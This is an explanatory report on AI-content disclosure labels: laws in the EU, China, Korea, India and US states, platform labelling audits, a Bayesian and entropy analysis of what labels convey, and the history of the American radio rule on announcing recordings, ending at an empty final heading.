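# How long disclosure labels last: earlier cases and what they predict for AI labels

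## Disclosure labels and the AI labels now required

A disclosure label is a notice to an audience of how something was made or altered, or of who paid for it. Examples include the word "Advertisement" above a newspaper column, the line about bioengineered ingredients on an American food packet and, formerly, a radio announcer's remark that the music came from a record. The discloser is the person or firm that must attach the notice, and the user is the person it should inform. Since 2025, a series of new laws in Asia, Europe and North America has required such labels for artificial intelligence (AI), covering pictures, voices and articles produced by software, and conversations in which one party is a machine.

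A disclosure label such as "AI-generated" identifies how something was made. It does not warn of a harm, as the text on a cigarette packet does, or certify that a product meets a standard, as an examiner's mark on a kettle or silver spoon does. A picture labeled "AI-generated" may be harmless, accurate and well made, and users have to work out what, if anything, its origin implies. Users sometimes confuse these kinds of label. Food companies fought labels on genetically modified ingredients partly because they expected shoppers to read a statement about origin as a warning about health.

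AI labels are most closely related to provenance marks, which are machine-readable data or watermarks that record where a file came from and how people or programs changed it. These marks may sit in the file's metadata or in the pattern of its pixels, sounds or words, and ordinary users need software to find them. AI companies now attach these marks to text as well as pictures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it will mark the text of its model Claude. Users learn nothing from a provenance mark until someone turns it into a disclosure label, for instance when a video platform reads the mark and puts a notice under the video.

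### The types of AI label

The table lists the main types of AI label that laws required in December 2026, with the date from which each law applied.

| Type | What it conveys | Where the law requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notice | The other party in the conversation is a machine | South Korea (January 2026), EU (August 2026); for companion chatbots only, New York (November 2025) and California (January 2026) |
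| Deepfake label | AI made or altered a realistic image, video or recording | China (September 2025), South Korea (January 2026), India (February 2026), EU (August 2026) |
| Text label | AI wrote the text | China (September 2025); EU (August 2026), for text on public matters |
| Machine-readable mark | Software can detect the AI origin of a file | China (September 2025), India (February 2026), California (August 2026), EU (August and December 2026) |
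| Advertising or political notice | An advertisement contains an AI-made performer, or a campaign message contains deceptive synthetic media | New York (political messages 2024, advertising June 2026) |

In a few areas, lawmakers have gone beyond requiring labels and imposed bans. South Korea's food and drug ministry decided in November 2026 to ban AI-generated experts from advertisements for food, drugs and cosmetics, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to ban ads on food, drugs, cosmetics featuring AI-generated experts* (2026). Labeling the expert as AI-generated does not exempt an advertisement from the ban. The EU now bans systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

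### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets labelling duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer, which might be a newspaper, an advertising agency or a self-employed video maker, uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes.

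According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must design chatbots, agents and avatars so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI. This duty covers systems that hold a real two-way exchange directly with people, not software that works in the background or communicates only with other machines. It also does not apply where the use of AI would be obvious to an average person who is reasonably well informed and observant. The Commission wants regulators to read this exception narrowly. But what is obvious depends on what people are used to, so the exception could grow as chatbots become common, even if the law does not change.

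Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must also add a machine-readable mark to the output so that software can detect its origin, using methods that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. The requirement does not cover source code, short strings of numbers or letters, messages that pass only between machines, or material that stays inside a closed production process, such as intermediate footage in film-making. A narrow exemption covers some business-to-business and industrial uses. The widest exemption is for AI that only assists with standard editing. How much this exempts depends heavily on where regulators draw the line, since photo editors and word processors now have AI features throughout.

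The Act makes deployers responsible for the visible labels. It defines a deepfake as a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that closely resembles an "existing" person, thing, place, organisation or event, and that people would wrongly take for genuine. The Commission reads "existing" broadly to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented flood in an invented town might qualify. Content can fall outside the definition because of its context, as with special effects in a film, which audiences do not expect to be a record of fact. The deployer must disclose the deepfake no later than when a person first encounters it, in a form the person can perceive without any tool, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the deployer need only disclose in a way that does not spoil the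 work.

AI text needs a label when a deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, which includes politics, public health, justice and consumer safety, among other subjects. The exemption is nearly as broad as the duty. No label is needed if a competent person has reviewed the substance, or an editor has exercised real control over it, and someone holds legal responsibility for publication. A spell-check does not count as review. News organisations that sign the EU's code of practice on these duties may rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. In practice, a newspaper with working editors can publish AI-drafted articles without labels, and the duty applies mainly to sites that publish AI text without human review.

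Article 50 also requires deployers of systems that read people's emotions or sort them by biometric traits to inform the people concerned. This notice is about what a machine is doing to a person, not the origin of content. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are exempt from all of these duties, with some limits.

Many of those who could disclose their use of AI are not required to. A private person who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media is outside the Act, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts is covered. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, also exclude some companies from the definition of a deployer. These include a company that hires an advertising agency and leaves the use of AI to the agency, and online platforms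 and broadcasters that only pass on other people's material. The Commission "strongly encouraged" these platforms and broadcasters to preserve the marks, but cannot require it under this Act. A correctly applied label can therefore be removed before it reaches the user without anyone breaching Article 50.

Nearly everything in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, including the chatbot notice, the deepfake and text labels, the emotion recognition notice, and the machine-readable mark for any generative system that reached the market on or after that day. Providers of older systems had four more months, but only for the marking duty. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, recorded the end of that grace period on 2 December. The later date matters because the generative products with the most users were already on sale in August. Content from before 2 August needs no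 label, though the Commission encourages deployers to add one.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office mainly covers systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model and systems inside the largest platforms and search engines. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code to make compliance easier. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the code's commitments on marking for providers and on labels for deployers, as well as an optional EU icon in three variants. By 18 November 2026, the Commission listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A firm that doesn't sign must prove compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

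### China, South Korea and India

China acted almost a year before the EU. According to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), four agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration issued labelling measures in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory technical standard. The measures, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), distinguish "explicit" labels, which users can see or hear, from "implicit" labels in the file's metadata. AI services must add implicit labels, and must also add explicit labels in the situations listed in an earlier regulation on synthetic media.

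The Chinese measures differ most from Article 50 in the work they give to platforms. A platform must check the metadata of what people upload, and the wording of its notice depends on what it finds:

- If the metadata contain an implicit label, the platform states that the content is synthetic.
- If they do not, but the uploader declares AI use, the notice is that the content might be synthetic.
- If there is neither label nor declaration, but the platform detects traces of generation, the notice is that the content is suspected of being synthetic.

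Users must also declare synthetic content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label or supply tools for doing so. A service may provide output without the visible label if a user asks for it, provided that the service has spelled out the user's responsibility and keeps the logs for at least six months. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Douyin, Xiaohongshu, DeepSeek and other large firms had put compliance measures in place, and that Zhipu AI's Qingyan chatbot adds a disclaimer to text that users copy from it. Caixin's own summary of the news carried the line "AI generated, for reference only".

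South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It binds "AI business operators", meaning firms that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. They must tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI and must label its output. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a machine-readable mark is enough for ordinary output that leaves the service if the operator also gives a text or voice notice at least once, but deepfakes need a label people can perceive, which in a video must normally stay on screen throughout.

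YouTubers who make films with OpenAI's video generator Sora and film studios that buy in AI effects count only as users under the Korean act, so they do not have to label their work. *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백…”별도 법률로 규율해야* (홍, 2026) reports that a lawyer at a seminar in Seoul in November 2026 criticised the lack of any duty on the social networks and streaming services where the output spreads. Enforcement has hardly started. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the responsible ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm.

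India added its rules to its regulations for online intermediaries through amendments that took effect in February 2026. The rules cover synthetic audio and images realistic enough to pass as genuine, but not plain text or routine editing. Services that let people create such material must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata. The largest social media services must also ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, check the answers by technical means, and display a label if the answer is yes.

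### California, New York and the platforms

American labelling law is mostly a set of narrow state laws. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. The operator must give clear notice that the companion is artificial wherever a reasonable person might take it for a human, and must remind users it knows to be minors of this at least every three hours. The state's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed a hidden disclosure, offer users the option of a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. The legislature set its start date for 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50.

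New York has its own rule for AI companions, which requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state also has the clearest example of an AI label in advertising. Since June 2026, an advertiser who knowingly uses a "synthetic performer", an AI-made figure that passes for a human actor, must disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, which is negligible for a national advertising campaign. A 2024 provision of the state's election law requires a notice on political messages that contain materially deceptive synthetic media.

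YouTube, TikTok and Meta also ask users to disclose realistic AI-made video or sound, and sometimes label posts themselves when a provenance mark or other signal suggests AI was used. These rules cover private uploaders whom European and Korean law does not, but a platform can change them at any time.

### The question

Almost all of these duties took effect within the past eighteen months. The record of AI labels is therefore too short to show by itself which duties will still exist in ten years, whether disclosers will still obey them, and whether users will learn anything from seeing a label or from seeing none. Older disclosure labels have much longer records, going back more than a century for sponsorship notices. Some of the rules behind them thrived, some lapsed, and a few survive mainly as text that few people read.

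## What it means for a label to last

A disclosure label can last in four senses. It is in force while a law or a platform's rules require it. It is applied if disclosers attach it where the rules require it. It is noticed if users see and understand it. It is informative if seeing the label, or seeing none, gives users good reason to change what they believe. A label can last in one sense and fail in another, as when a disclosure rule survives mainly as text few people read. Legislators and platforms decide whether a label is in force, disclosers decide whether to apply it, and designers have a large say in whether users notice it. Nobody decides whether it is informative, because that depends partly on how common the labelled feature has become.

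### In force and applied

The statute book or the platform's terms show whether a label is still required, but checking that the duty exists is not enough. Lawmakers can keep a requirement but apply it to fewer cases, a change known as scope narrowing. A duty can also shrink without any amendment, as the EU's chatbot notice may if its exception for obvious cases comes to cover more of them. And a duty can be in force with little enforcement, as in South Korea. Whether a rule survives at all depends largely on who gains from defending it.

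Compliance audits estimate coverage, the share of items needing a label that carry one. One method is an upload test, in which auditors post material they know to be AI-made and count the labels that appear. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, did this in late 2025 with 516 posts on five platforms and found correct labels on 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported a second round in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% of the AI content, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

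The alternative is to collect posts that real users see and have experts judge which are AI-made. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used both methods on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. For their upload test in September 2026, they made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten AI tools. A day after uploading them, they found labels on 36 of 59 posts (61%). Missing provenance marks did not cause most of the missing labels, since 15 of the 17 files carried a detectable mark. They also searched the platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 400 of the resulting posts. They identified 43 deepfakes, and 14 of these (33%) carried a platform's AI label.

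The upload test uses a known number of AI-made items, but a clip of a stranger walking down a street, posted from an empty account, is unlike most of what people share. The sample of real posts is more representative, but the experts have to recognise AI content by eye and will miss the best fakes.

The 29 unlabelled deepfakes do not amount to 29 breaches of the law, because Article 50 does not bind private uploaders. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large platforms, only lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures a platform might take against serious risks. The rules can be in force, and most people required to disclose can obey them, while most deepfakes in a user's feed carry no label. Conversely, X does not explicitly require creators to label AI content, but it automatically labelled 7 of the 17 test uploads.

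### Noticed and informative

Some labels that count as applied in an audit are hard for users to find. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample, 60% of the AI labels on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away. Another 14 posts had a small Gemini logo in the bottom right corner, which indicates AI use only to viewers who know that Gemini is an AI model.

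Researchers use recognition tests to measure whether people notice a label. The US Federal Trade Commission ran one on advertisements in search results and news pages and tracked participants' eyes. One group saw the original pages, and another saw the same advertisements with clearer disclosures. The test was small, with 48 participants and eight sets of web pages, according to the law firm Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are*. The FTC concluded that modest design changes could greatly raise the share of people who recognise an advertisement.

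Researchers test whether a label changes what users believe by showing the same item to groups with and without the label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the label worked almost perfectly as measured by recognition. The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. The label did not significantly change that shift, how accurate participants rated the message, or how willing they were to share it, though the experiment could have missed a small effect.

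*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) did find that labels made people rate a text as less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy it described. But support for the policy did not change significantly, which agrees with Gallegos and colleagues' result.

Deepfake videos are a harder test, because a video that the viewer knows to be fabricated is no evidence about the event it shows. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a secretly filmed video of a fictional official confessing to taking a bribe. Participants rated his guilt from −3 to +3. In the second of three experiments, the average was 2.14 for people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 for people who first read that this specific video was a deepfake, and −0.29 for a control group whose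 version had noise over the incriminating words. The warning therefore removed more than half of the video's influence, but even people who believed the warning still drew on the confession. The researchers could not rule out that some participants treated the video as a clue within a story, since the official was fictional.

These experiments measure how users respond to a label, but a label is informative if it gives them good reason to respond, whether or not they do. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants had an excellent reason to discount the video but only partly did so. In other cases, people react strongly to a label that gives them almost no reason to.

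### How much a user can learn from a label

A label's value to a well-informed user depends on three quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of all items that are AI-made. The coverage, c, is the share of AI-made items that carry the label. The error rate, f, is the share of human-made items that carry it by mistake. Because c counts all AI-made items, a legal exemption from labelling lowers it just as a violation does. If a newspaper lawfully publishes AI-drafted articles without labels, for example, the lack of a label becomes slightly weaker evidence that a person wrote an article.

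Out of every 1,000 items, 1,000p are AI-made, and 1,000pc of those have a label. The other 1,000(1 − p) are human-made, and 1,000(1 − p)f of those have one too. The chance that a labelled item is AI-made is the number of labelled AI items divided by the number of all labelled items:

P(AI | label) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The same count for the unlabelled items gives:

P(AI | no label) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

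Both use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The table applies them to three situations. In all three, 1% of human-made items carry the label by mistake.

| Base rate and coverage | Labelled items per 1,000 | Unlabelled items per 1,000 | Chance that a labelled item is AI-made | Chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05, c = 0.9 | 45 AI, 9.5 human | 5 AI, 940.5 human | 0.83 | 0.005 |
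| p = 0.5, c = 0.3 | 150 AI, 5 human | 350 AI, 495 human | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| p = 0.95, c = 0.9 | 855 AI, 0.5 human | 95 AI, 49.5 human | 0.999 | 0.66 |

When AI content is rare and most of it is labelled, the label works as its designers intended. Seeing a label should raise a user's estimate that an item is AI-made from 5% to 83%, and seeing none nearly rules AI out. When half of all items are AI-made and 30% of those are labelled, a label is highly reliable, but its absence lowers the probability only from 50% to 41%. When 95% of items are AI-made, a label confirms what a user should already assume, and an unlabelled item is still probably AI-made even though disclosers label nine AI items in ten.

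While AI content is rare, mistaken labels do the most to make labelling unreliable. If 5% of items are AI-made and 90% of those are labelled, raising the share of human-made items labelled by mistake from 1% to 10% would cut the chance that a labelled item is AI-made from 83% to 32%. Once AI content is common, mistaken labels hardly matter, and missing labels become the main problem. If 95% of items are AI-made and 1% of human-made items are labelled by mistake, more than about 94.8% of AI-made items must be labelled before an unlabelled item is more likely to be human-made than AI-made, and about 99.4% before the chance that it is human-made reaches 90%.

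Coverage was 33% in both the first Indicator audit and the deepfake sample, which is near the second row. The 500 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined give a rough ceiling for f. They found no clear sign of AI or other synthetic production in 323 of the posts, and five of those 323 carried an AI label. If all five labels were wrong, f would be about 1.5%, but some were probably right. Error rates can be far higher when platforms label by topic or keyword. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) cites an analysis of TikTok's COVID-19 warning labels in which 37.3% of the videos examined had a warning but contained only benign information.

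Platforms have weak procedures for finding such errors in AI labels. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) counted 13 platforms whose policies provide for automatic labelling. Of these, only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal an AI label on their human-made work. YouTube has since begun letting creators remove the labels that its internal detection system adds.

The same label can be much more informative on one platform than on another, because the share of AI-generated posts varies widely. Pangram, which sells AI-text detection software, scanned more than a million posts between April and June 2026. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop*, it classed 41% of long posts on LinkedIn as fully AI-generated, about 10% of those on Substack, and 2% of replies on Reddit. At those rates, if each site labelled 90% of its AI-generated posts and wrongly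 labelled 1% of the human-written ones, a labelled LinkedIn post would have a 98% chance of being AI-generated, and a labelled Reddit reply would have a 65% chance.

The absence of milk from a dark chocolate bar's ingredient list gave shoppers almost no information. For its *Survey of Milk in Dark Chocolate Products*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bought 94 dark chocolate products in 2013 and 2014. Six listed milk as an ingredient and 88 did not. Fox News' *Dark chocolate often not what it seems, FDA warns* (2015) reported that 51 of the 88 contained milk. The base rate of milk was thus about 61%, and coverage was 6 out of the 57 products that contained it. For a shopper with an allergy, seeing no milk in the ingredients lowered the probability of milk only from 61% to 58%. Some of the 88 packets carried a warning such as "may contain milk", but a third of those that did not mention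 milk at all still contained it.

### Entropy and the cost of labelling the common case

Entropy, a quantity from information theory, puts a ceiling on what any label can achieve. It measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about a question before learning the answer. The result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. If a coin lands heads 95% of the time, the result is worth less, because a person who always guesses heads is seldom wrong. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p, the formula is:

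H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Even a perfect label, with full coverage and no errors, can give a user at most H(p) bits of information per item on average, where p is the share of items made by AI. This limit is 1 bit when p is 50%. It is 0.29 bits at both 5% and 95%, because a user who always assumes "AI" at 95% is right as often as one who always assumes "human" at 5%. An AI label can therefore have little value either when AI content is rare or when nearly all content is made by AI.

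Imperfect labels provide less information, measured as the user's uncertainty before looking for the label minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For the three situations in the table, the amounts are about 0.21, 0.14 and 0.15 bits. The label in the second row provides only a seventh of the possible 1 bit because its coverage is so poor. The labels in the first and third rows have the same coverage, error rate and ceiling of 0.29 bits, but the one in the third row provides less because unlabelled AI-made items outnumber the few human-made ones.

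A perfect AI label conveys an average of 0.29 bits per item whether 5% or 95% of items are AI-made, but at 95% disclosers have to label 950 of every 1,000 items instead of 50. People tend to stop noticing a label that appears on nearly everything. Labelling the 50 human-made items instead would give users the same information. As a feature becomes normal, labelling the exceptions takes less work, usually with an opposite claim such as "live", "non-GMO" or "human-made". Anja Bechmann, a media researcher who helped to lead the drafting of the EU's labelling code, already sees this difficulty with AI labels. She told Aarhus University that using AI to create content, fully or partially, "has almost become the norm".

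Labelling only the exception saves effort only if people use the label honestly. Many people could gain by passing off AI-made work as their own, while hardly anyone gains by doing the reverse. Suppose that 95% of items are AI-made, that 90% of human authors attach a "human-made" label and that 5% of AI-made items carry it falsely. Out of 1,000 items, 45 would carry the label truthfully and 47.5 falsely, so it would be right less than half the time. Food regulators can control this problem by testing products. When officials in Pennsylvania and Michigan sampled chocolate products labelled "dairy free" in 2022 and 2023, they found milk in 13 of 210, according to the FDA. The absence of a milk label was far less reliable, though the two surveys covered different products. No laboratory test can check a "human-made" label on an essay with similar reliability.

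### What the formula leaves out

The formulas assume that users know p, c and f, but in practice people guess. Gallegos and colleagues showed some participants a message without a label and asked who had written it. All the messages were AI-written, but 39% thought a human had written theirs, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. Taste also affects the guess. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who saw art without labels tended to credit the works they liked to humans, whether or not a human had made them.

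How people react to a label depends to some extent on what else they believe is in the set. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and presented them as AI-written or human-written. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed the set contained both kinds. This fits the entropy argument, since a label can only separate items in a mixed set, though the formula concerns who wrote the profile, not whether the host is trustworthy.

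Users often want to know something other than whether content was made with AI. An AI label gives a good reason to doubt a claim only if claims that come with AI images are false more often than others. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports an experiment deliberately designed so that they were not. The researchers showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 social media posts, half with AI images and half with human-made ones, and in each half six claims were true and six false. The labels could not help anyone tell true from false, but participants who saw them used them for that purpose. Compared with people who saw no labels, they were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but they also believed fewer of the true claims with AI images and more of the false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims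 from false ones.

A third group saw the same posts with one label in three wrong, so P(AI | label) was 0.67, compared with 1 for the group with correct labels. People kept relying on the labels, although many participants in the project's focus groups had predicted that they would lose confidence in a label after seeing such mistakes.

Users also differ in which AI content they care about. One focus group member wanted labels on pictures of politicians and global events but was indifferent to dogs, pies and cars. Others care more about why someone used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu in which readers responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher's stated reason for using them was to protect someone's privacy rather than cost. The same review distinguishes labels that describe how content was made from labels that warn it may mislead. Both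 kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels about AI origin alone did little to discourage people from engaging with the posts.

The formulas also treat "AI-made" as a yes-or-no property. Sekwenz lists beauty filters, AI-generated captions, extended backgrounds and swapped faces as cases that fit neither "real" nor "fake". Where the line is drawn changes p, the base rate. If a spelling correction counted as AI use, the base rate for text would be close to 100% and even a perfect label would be nearly useless. Counting only fully generated text would make the base rate lower and the label more useful.

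A label can also matter when it informs nobody. A duty to disclose gives a regulator something definite to check, because a missing notice is easier to prove than an intention to deceive. The duty may also change what disclosers do. In *Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) concluded from a review of research that in many cases disclosure rules hardly affect the people who receive the information but significantly affect those who provide it, "sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse". In three experiments by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who had to disclose conflicts of interest became more likely to refuse the conflicts, so they would have nothing to disclose. Earlier research had found that advisers who could not avoid a conflict felt free to give more biased advice once they had disclosed it. An AI label could have either effect. Newspaper editors who dislike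 printing "AI-generated" may keep a human writer, and a website's editors may feel less need to check whether its articles are true once they have added the notice.

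## A technology that became normal: recorded sound on American radio

Since the 1920s, American radio stations have had to disclose at least some recordings to listeners. At first an announcer had to identify the source of every recorded piece of music. Today stations have to announce a recording only if time matters to the material or if they have tried to make it seem live. Recordings went from a sign of a second-rate station to the ordinary content of radio within about thirty years, so the rule is a useful test of whether a label loses its value as the labelled feature becomes common.

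In the early 1920s, live performance was a mark of a good station. From 1922, the Department of Commerce reserved its Class B licences, which came with more power and a second wavelength, for stations that did not play phonograph records. In a 1924 speech to a radio conference, published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, said that broadcasting "would die in 24 hours" if it were limited to records. A station that could not afford an orchestra therefore had good reason to let listeners mistake its records for live music.

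### The orders of 1927 to 1929

Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in 1927 to license stations. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which replaced it in 1934, keeps an index of old radio bulletins that lists a 1927 regulation on mechanical reproduction. The Federal Radio Commission then went further in General Order 52, which prescribed the words announcers had to use.

The Federal Radio Commission (1929) wrote in its annual report that stations had come up with an extreme variety of announcements, and that announcers tended to describe a recording in whatever way flattered the station. The commission therefore fixed the terms, such as "phonograph records" and "mechanical piano player", for any recording that the public could buy and play at home. Announcers had to identify every number this way because people tuned in and out and might miss a notice at the start of the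 programme.

The commission said that any broadcast that tended to deceive listeners was against the public interest, the standard Congress had set in the Radio Act of 1927. It denied that the order expressed disapproval of records. But it also said that it did not believe excessive use of them was in the public interest, and that it judged each station partly on how much it used records, at what times, and whether local talent was available. So a station that announced a phonograph record twenty times in an evening was also giving the commission, which renewed its licence, evidence of how much it used records.

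The order set looser rules for transcriptions, which were recordings made specially for broadcasting. Some firms supplied stations with complete recorded programmes, including the music, the advertisements and sometimes even the station's call letters. The commission also expected that stations might want to record European programmes and play them a few hours later, when Americans were awake. It thought it improper to make stations call these recordings phonograph records. Stations could choose their own wording, but they could lose their licence if it misled listeners. They also had to keep a list of the phrases they used and provide it on request.

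In the annual report, the commission said that it did not feel called upon to supply an exact announcement for transcriptions, but it soon did so in General Order 78. According to microgroove.jp's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commision (No. 78, December 5, 1929)*, the order required stations to say "This program is an electrical transcription made exclusively for broadcast purposes." The announcement disclosed the recording but also advertised it a little, since listeners learned that they could not buy it in a shop.

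### How the rule shrank

The prescribed wording did not last long. REC Networks' *The $50,000 Question*, a history of the rule by the radio advocate Michelle Bradley, reprints the version from a 1935 trade yearbook, by then known as Rule 176. Stations could now use any clear and commonly understood wording, and they no longer had to announce incidental recordings such as background music. A continuous transcribed programme on several discs needed a notice at the start and at least every fifteen minutes. Stations still had to announce each ordinary record.

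In 1936, the World Broadcasting System, which produced transcribed programmes, asked the FCC whether stations had to announce every one-minute recorded spot. The National Association of Broadcasters supported the request and the American Federation of Musicians, the players' union, opposed it. The FCC decided that it had to protect listeners from deception, and artists and producers from "unreasonable injury", but also had to consider the finances of stations that provided a free service. It still required stations to announce recordings of any length, with a few exceptions, but reduced the number of notices. Recordings shorter than five minutes needed one notice at the start. Longer ones needed notices at the start, at the end and every fifteen minutes, though stations did not have to interrupt a long speech, play, opera or symphony.

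By 1941, the interval between notices had grown to half an hour. The rules printed in Radio Annual (1941) also treated a series of records as one item, so a disc jockey could play records for half an hour with one notice at the start and another at the end. The exemptions now covered background music, sound effects, theme tunes, and recorded announcements identifying the station or sponsor. The commission had written General Order 52 for listeners who tuned in late, but under these rules a person who tuned in five minutes into a half-hour of records heard no notice until the programme was over.

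According to Broadcasting (1945), the FCC's first television rules required only one announcement, at either the beginning or the end of the recording or programme. In December 1946, the FCC exempted recorded radio programmes of one minute or less, as World had asked ten years earlier. Television Digest (1946) reported that this was the only change to come out of a hearing on the rule. A three-second notice takes up a twentieth of a one-minute commercial, so stations and their advertisers had an obvious interest in the exemption.

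The largest cut to the announcement requirement came in 1956. After that, according to REC Networks, stations had to announce a recording only if time was especially significant to the programme and listeners would get the impression that it was live. Ordinary recorded music needed no announcement.

The rule is now section 73.1208 of the FCC's regulations. The version in FindLaw's *Broadcast of taped, filmed, or recorded material*, current to January 2025, requires an announcement at the beginning of recorded material if time is of special significance, or if the station makes "an affirmative attempt" to create the impression of a live broadcast. Either condition is now enough, whereas the 1956 wording that REC Networks quotes required both. But the 1956 rule also covered impressions that a station created by accident, which now require an announcement only if time is of special significance.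 The current rule exempts recorded commercials, promotions and public service announcements, even when they sound live.

The table shows how many announcements each version requires for an hour of twenty phonograph records, a one-minute recorded commercial, and an hour-long talk programme, recorded on several discs, that the station presents as live.

| Version of the rule | Hour of twenty records | One-minute commercial | Hour of talk presented as live |
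|---|---|---|---|
| General Order 52 (by 1929) | 20 | 1 | At least 1 |
| Rule 176 (1935) | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Rules in 1941 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| After December 1946 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Present text | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is a clear case of scope narrowing. Between 1935 and 1956, the disclosure rule went from covering nearly every recording on the air to covering a small minority of them. The FCC never abolished the rule, and it appeared in every edition of the regulations, so a lawyer checking only whether it was in force would have missed the change. The FCC's *Rules Governing Radio Broadcast Services* (1949), for example, has separate sections on mechanical records for AM, FM and educational FM stations, and one on mechanical reproductions for television.

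### Why it shrank

Bradley traces the original rule to the musicians' and actors' unions, which were powerful at many stations, and says it became a consumer protection measure as station bands disappeared and recorded music spread. The documents support part of this. The union fought World's request in 1936, and the FCC named injury to artists as a reason for keeping the requirement. But the 1929 report justified the announcements entirely by the need to prevent deception and mentioned local talent only as a factor in judging stations. Whether or not musicians were responsible for the rule, they probably helped to keep it broad. Once few stations employed them, the broad rule had lost the supporters with the most to gain from it.

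Many of the new stations of the 1930s were small and could not pay for a house band, so they depended on records and transcriptions. They would have had to announce recordings more often than rich stations with their own orchestras, which made few such announcements.

NBC and CBS delayed the change by refusing for years to carry recorded programmes, with rare exceptions, so their listeners could assume without a label that a show was live. In 1946, Bing Crosby, one of the biggest stars in radio, took his show to ABC, which let him record it in advance. He used discs at first and switched to magnetic tape the following year. NBC and CBS dropped their bans by the end of the decade. Tape was still a novelty when Crosby moved to ABC. The issue of Television Digest that reported the one-minute exemption also reported that an Indiana company was starting to make tape, at an estimated $1.50 for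 a half-hour spool.

Listeners needed the label more with tape than with discs. Surface noise often revealed a disc, but a good tape recording was hard to tell from a live performance. The FCC nevertheless cut the rule back ten years later. How easily listeners could detect a recording seems to have mattered less than how common recordings had become and how much trouble the announcements caused.

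The formulas for a label's value help to explain which part of the rule survived. By the mid-1950s, most music on the radio came from records, so the base rate was close to 100% and a notice gave listeners almost no information. Live broadcasts of ball games, news reports and phone-in programmes remained common, so listeners could not safely assume that these were either live or recorded. The 1956 rule kept the label for roughly the programmes where it was still informative. It also kept the label where a mistake could have consequences for the listener, such as time wasted calling a studio where nobody would answer.

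### The live broadcast rule in 2020

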